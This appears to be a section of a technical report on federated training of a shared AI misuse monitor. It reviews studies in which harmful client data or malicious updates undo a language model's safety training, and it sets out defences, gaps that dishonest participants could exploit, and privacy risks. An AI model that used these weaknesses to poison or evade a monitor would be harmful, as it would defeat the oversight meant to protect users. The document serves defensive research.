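Federated training is slow compared with how quickly agents act. Suppose the companies complete one training round a week and an agent uses a new trick. Even if a reviewer labels the session the same day, the example may not enter the shared monitor until a week later, and one example among millions may change very little. In that week, an agent working at the average pace of Anthropic's agents makes about 7,500 more decisions. Companies can respond to a new trick much faster with the shared indicators described earlier.

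The procedure does not check that a company took part honestly, or at all. A company that sends back the parameters unchanged slows the training slightly and still receives the finished monitor. A company could also leave out the sessions in which its agents behaved worst, which may be the most useful ones. Each company also reports its own number of sessions, which determines its weight in the average. If one of the twenty claims 5 million a day instead of 500,000, its weight rises from 5% to 34%.

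The group can cap the weight of each company's contribution. A trusted execution environment can provide evidence that a company ran the agreed training program, but not that the records it used were real and complete. The most useful check is probably to plant known harmful sessions at each company and count how many are flagged, as already suggested for auditors. This tests whether the company runs the monitor and whether the monitor works, and both matter more than who contributed to it.

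### How clients' data can undo safety training

Language models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests late in their training, and further training on harmful examples can undo this. A company that trains a model alone can search its data for such examples first. In federated learning, the server can't do this search because it never receives the data. The problem matters most if companies share a language model, such as an assistant or a second-tier monitor that reasons in writing.

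Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, measured how harmful client data affects Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They divided 20,000 questions and answers among 20 simulated clients and made 30% of each client's answers harmful. Five clients took part in each of 50 rounds. They trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the main model fixed. The model responded safely to 99.6% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, before this training and to 72.5% afterwards.

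The researchers first tried a filter, Llama Guard 3, which each client runs on its own data before training. Without further training, the filter caught only 0.5% of the harmful answers. After training on similar data, it caught 73.7%, but its published precision implies that it also removed about a quarter of the harmless answers. About 13% of the remaining answers were still harmful, and the safety score recovered only to 81.2%.

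Constitutional AI worked much better. The server has the shared model critique and revise its own answers according to written principles, then trains it on the revised answers. This raised the score to 96.2%, or 96.3% with the filter added. Noh and Baek limited this step to 3.2 minutes per round, compared with 80 minutes for a full pass through the data.

Federated training also cut the model's general helpfulness score from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10, and the filter didn't restore it, so the training data may have been unsuitable in other ways. The main comparison has no run on harmless data alone, so it can't show how much of the lost safety came from the harmful answers.

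Clients can also cause this damage without meaning to. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a developer who discusses vulnerable code with an assistant. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters across ten simulated clients on about 16,000 examples, 40% of them harmful. The share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 10.8% to 30.8%.

The filter has 25 million parameters, which is small enough to run on a phone. When it flags a request, the client trains the model to prefer a standard refusal over the original answer. This reduced the share of harmful answers to 14.0%. Deleting the flagged examples reduced it only to 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the added refusals. The model's score on a test of truthfulness had fallen from 46.9% to 33.9%, and the defence raised it only to 38.9%.

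Both filters run on the client's own machine. They can help a careless client, but a malicious one can simply switch its filter off.

### Detecting malicious clients from their updates

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious clients without reading anyone's data. They simulated ten clients with 500 examples each, and the malicious ones trained on harmful examples. Llama 3.1 responded safely to 90.8% of AdvBench requests when all ten clients were honest, 60.8% when two were malicious, and 51.7% when three were.

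Their detector is a linear probe, like those used on a model's activations, but its input is the changes that a client has made to the adapter. It estimates the probability that the client is malicious, and the server gives suspicious clients less weight. The best version restored the score to 91.9% with three malicious clients and added about 3% to the training time.

That version has each client train a second adapter from a fixed starting point, and the probe checks only this second adapter. A dishonest client could presumably train it on harmless data. A version that checks the final real update, which the server receives anyway, scored 84.4%. The probe's training data also came from the same public datasets as the simulated clients' data, though the examples were different. A new kind of harmful data would be a harder test. The probe also needs retraining for each underlying model.

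In *Safe-FCL* (October 2026), Ma, Hu and colleagues addressed part of this problem. They trained Llama 3.1 on four subjects in succession, from physical safety to digital security, with three malicious clients out of ten. Their detector learns from each new subject while protecting what it learned from earlier ones. The server can also reduce the weight of one part of a client's update and keep the rest.

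At the end, the model responded safely to 92.5% of harmful requests, compared with 53.8% under plain averaging and 92.1% for the best version of Safe-FedLLM. The scores are consistent with a test of about 429 requests per subject, so the last two systems would differ by roughly seven answers out of 1,700. The gap was wider after the third subject, when the scores were 85.5% and 80.5%.

| Study | Model size | Clients | Harmful data | Safe responses without it | Safe responses with it | With the best defence |
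|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and Baek | 8 billion | 20 | 30% of each client's examples | 99.6% (before federated training) | 72.5% | 96.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 10 | 40% of all examples | 89.2% (before federated training) | 69.2% | 86.0% |
| Tao and colleagues | 8 billion | 10 | 3 malicious clients | 90.8% (honest clients only) | 51.7% | 91.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 billion | 10 | 3 malicious clients | not reported | 53.8% | 92.5% |

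These models are small by current standards, every client was a slice of a public dataset, and no real organisation took part. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or work together, and both kinds are likely if the shared model is valuable. Some of the scores come from searching the answers for certain phrases. When Tao and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, the scores were 75.8% with honest clients, 14.8% with three malicious ones and 77.1% with the defence.

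Companies that don't trust each other would find constitutional AI the easiest defence in the table to use, because it doesn't depend on honest clients and the server needs only the combined model, not individual updates. But a client could train the model to misbehave only in rare situations, and a good average score on AdvBench wouldn't rule that out.

### Replacing the average

A faulty client can do more direct damage by distorting the average. Suppose four companies want to change a parameter by 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth sends 488. The average is 100 instead of 3. The fifth company could move it further, in either direction, by sending a more extreme number. Averaging is a linear rule, meaning that it multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds the results. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear rule tolerates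 even one client that can send anything it likes.

The server can use the median instead, which is 3 in this example. It sorts the proposed values for each parameter and takes the middle one. A *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) gives the formula as

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U} x$$

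where *m* is the number of clients, β the share of values removed from each end and *U* the set of values that remain. With five companies and β = 0.2, the server removes 2 and 488 and gets 3.33.

When every client's data come from the same source, the trimmed mean does about as well as any method can. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), its error is of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

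where α is the share of faulty clients and *n* the number of examples at each client. Adding clients shrinks only the second term, so it doesn't reduce the damage from a fixed share of faulty ones. More examples at every client reduce both.

Large models are harder to protect because both rules treat each parameter separately, and small errors add up across parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, under weaker assumptions, the rules' error can be √*d* times the best possible, where *d* is the number of parameters. For a monitor with five million parameters, that factor is about 2,200.

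Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. It also needs a clear majority of honest clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an error bound for a variant of Krum, and the bound grows with the factor 1 + *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), where *f* of *n* clients are faulty. The factor is 1.2 when three of twenty clients are faulty and 5.5 when nine are.

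These rules did little against harmful training data in Tao and colleagues' main test. The trimmed mean scored 51.5%, no better than the plain average, and a version of Krum scored 60.2%. A harmful update doesn't have to contain extreme numbers, so the rules can miss it. The server also picked only three of the ten clients for each round. When three of the ten were malicious, they formed a majority in about 18% of rounds, and a median can't protect against a malicious majority.

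### Honest clients with unusual data

A rule that ignores unusual updates will also ignore updates from honest clients whose records are unusual, even though learning from harms that only one company has seen was a main reason to train together. Suppose only one of the twenty companies has encountered the calendar trick. To teach the monitor about it, that company proposes to change a parameter by 20, while the other nineteen propose no change. Averaging the proposals changes the parameter by 1, so the monitor learns a little, but the median is 0, so with that rule the monitor learns nothing about the trick, however many rounds the companies complete.

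In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed this with handwritten digits. They trained a model across 20 clients, all honest. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different clients had different digits.

| Rule | Accuracy with similar clients | Accuracy with different clients | With different clients, after bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
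| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Models below 90% had learned only the two or three most common digits. A monitor that failed in a similar way would be good at recognising common misuse but would miss the rare kinds.

The researchers' remedy is *bucketing*. The server randomly pairs the clients, averages each pair and then applies the median or Krum to the averages. Unusual honest clients influence their pair's average, so the rule can't consistently ignore them. But each faulty client also corrupts its pair's average. If three of twenty clients are faulty, up to three of the ten pairs are corrupted, so the faulty share can double from 15% to 30%. If five are faulty, up to half the pairs are corrupted and the median is no longer reliable.

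*Centred clipping* did best, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it. The server limits how far each update can be from a starting guess, then averages the results. With a guess of 0 and a limit of 10, the proposals of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 488 average 4.4, because the 488 counts as 10. The company that knows the calendar trick keeps half its influence, because its 20 also becomes 10. A suitable limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know in advance.

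No rule can solve the problem completely, because the server can't distinguish an attack from an honest update based on unusual data. In the calendar example, the right answer is 1 if the unusual company is honest and 0 if it is lying. The server receives the same twenty numbers either way, so any value it outputs is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Let δ be the share of faulty clients and ζ² a measure of how much the honest clients' gradients differ. For any training method, there are cases where the remaining error (the squared length of the gradient) is at least proportional to

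$$\delta\,\zeta^2$$

Longer training doesn't reduce this. If the honest clients' gradients differ twice as much, ζ² and the minimum error are four times as large.

The researchers also found an exception for models with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. They consider modern neural networks usually large enough to do this. The honest clients' updates shrink as training proceeds, so a faulty client's update stands out. The exception may not apply if clients contradict each other, as the bank and the security firm do when they label requests for attack code differently, because no shared monitor, however large, can fit both labels.

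### Hiding updates makes them hard to inspect

The server needs each company's update to compute a median, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum. The companies therefore have to give up some privacy or some protection against bad updates.

Differential privacy creates a related conflict, even when the server receives each update separately. If the companies don't trust the server, each has to add noise before sending anything, and the noise makes it harder to recognise a bad update. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated the cost. Suppose *f* of *n* clients may be malicious, each client has *m* records, the model has *d* parameters and ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the training error is at least of the order of

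$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right]$$

The first term is the error due to privacy alone. The last is the error due to tolerating malicious clients when the honest clients have different data. It multiplies out to *fG*²/*n*, which has the same form as Karimireddy and colleagues' limit, with *f*/*n* in place of δ and *G* in place of ζ. The middle term is extra error that arises only when the group wants both privacy and tolerance of malicious clients.

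This extra error is smaller than the word "trilemma" suggests. The ratio of the middle term to the first is *f*/*d*, so with three malicious companies and a monitor of five million parameters, the extra error is less than a millionth of the error due to privacy. Keeping it that low requires a special way of combining updates, which the researchers designed. The median has no such guarantee, because the known bound on its extra error also grows with *d*.

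For a large monitor, the first term is usually the bigger problem. It grows in proportion to the number of parameters, falls to a quarter if every client has twice as many records, and rises fourfold if ε is halved. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that as a model grows, it becomes less accurate unless the group accepts weaker privacy or finds more participants, and that each client has to send more data. The first term would be a thousand times smaller for a probe with 5,000 weights than for a monitor with five million, which is a good reason to share the smallest model that does the job.

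The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on whom the companies distrust. Allouah and colleagues note that if the server is trustworthy and only the published model needs protection, privacy and robustness reinforce each other, because both limit how much any single contribution can change the result. If the companies trust the hardware, a trusted execution environment could provide such a server by computing the median inside its protected area.

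Companies that want to keep secure aggregation can ask each client for a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows cryptographically that a statement about its hidden update is true without revealing the update. For example, a client can prove that its update's magnitude is within an agreed limit. One of twenty equally weighted companies could then shift the average by at most a twentieth of that limit in a round. But the proof doesn't verify the records used to produce the update, so a company that trained on wrongly labelled sessions would still pass, and it could repeat the small shift every week.

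The server could also apply secure aggregation within groups. If it puts the twenty companies into five groups of four, it receives five sums and can take their median. Two malicious companies can corrupt at most two of the five sums, though three in different groups could corrupt a majority. But each company's update is hidden among only four instead of twenty, and the median can still exclude a company with unusual data, along with the rest of its group.

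### Updates can reveal the records behind them

Keeping records on a company's own machines doesn't by itself keep them private, because the updates it shares depend on the records. Allouah and colleagues list studies in which a server or another client inferred sensitive facts from updates or reconstructed individual records.

The linear probe described earlier shows how directly this can happen. If a company trains it for one step on a single session, with activations *x*, true label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability *P*, the gradients for the weights and for the constant *b* are

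$$g_w = (P - y)\,x \qquad\qquad g_b = P - y$$

Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, so the update contains the session's exact activations, which may reveal a good deal about its text. When the company trains on thousands of sessions at once, the update contains a mixture that is much harder to separate. The risk is therefore higher for small batches and for companies with few records.

Secure aggregation hides each company's update from the server, but every participant still receives the finished monitor. Someone with a copy may be able to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding noise, but the noise weakened the shared model in the trial with five simulated banks. It also tends to hide rare events, as it does in private statistics.

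The guarantee in Allouah and colleagues' analysis covers individual records, which may not be what a company most wants to protect. Suppose a bank wants to hide that criminals have found a weakness in its payment system, and 100 of its sessions reveal the weakness. A guarantee of ε = 1 per session can weaken to ε = 100 for all 100 together, which gives no meaningful protection. Companies should therefore treat their updates as confidential records and agree in advance who may store them and for how long.

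### Whose idea of harm the model learns

Even with honest clients and perfect privacy, the companies may disagree about what the monitor should flag. Suppose twelve of the twenty companies label requests for attack code as misuse, eight label them as routine, and each company has the same number of such requests. A shared classifier will learn to score these requests at about 60%. With a threshold of 50%, it flags them everywhere, including at the eight companies that consider them routine.

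Whose view prevails depends on how the companies are weighted. If the eight companies had much more data, FedAvg would favour them and the same classifier would let the requests through. Counting every company equally would favour the twelve. Neither choice is neutral, and the training procedure can't determine which is right.

The problem is harder for language models because they have to balance several aims. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained on clients' example answers can still produce harmful ones. They therefore consider further training on human values necessary in many cases. One open challenge they list is how to do this when clients can't access the model's internals.

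*FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for clients that can train the model themselves. Each client has the model answer prompts, and separate reward models score the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each quality produces its own gradient, and the gradients often conflict. Earlier methods sent all the gradients to the server. In FIRM, the client combines them and sends a single update, which cuts traffic to a half with two qualities and a fifth with five.

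To combine the gradients *g*ⱼ, the client chooses weights λⱼ that add up to 1 and minimise

$$\Big\| \sum_j \lambda_j\, g_j \Big\|^2 + \beta\, \|\lambda\|^2$$

The first part searches for a direction that improves every quality at once. Alone, it is unstable because small random differences between clients can produce very different weights, so the updates partly cancel. The second part keeps the weights closer to equal, and a larger β makes them steadier. In experiments, this made training smoother and gave better combinations of scores.

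The instability that Nourzad and colleagues call "disagreement drift" arises from sampling noise rather than a disagreement about values, and it occurs even when all the clients have the same data and aims. Their proof, which covers a simplified version of the method, shows that training approaches a *Pareto-stationary* point, where no small change to the model would improve every quality at once. Many models fit this description. A model that refuses nearly everything can fit it, since making the model more helpful would make it less harmless, and so can a model that answers nearly everything.

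FIRM lets the operator choose between such models by setting a preference for each quality. The final weights differ from these preferences. For example, if the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness have length 1 and are at right angles, preferences of 4 and 1 produce weights of about 62% and 38%. An operator would therefore have to try several settings and test the resulting models.

Someone still has to set those preferences and choose the reward models, which define what counts as harmless. If one company supplies the reward model for harmlessness, the other nineteen train on that company's definition, even though no records leave their machines. To reduce this risk, people from each company could label the same few hundred sessions before training begins, which would show where their definitions differ.
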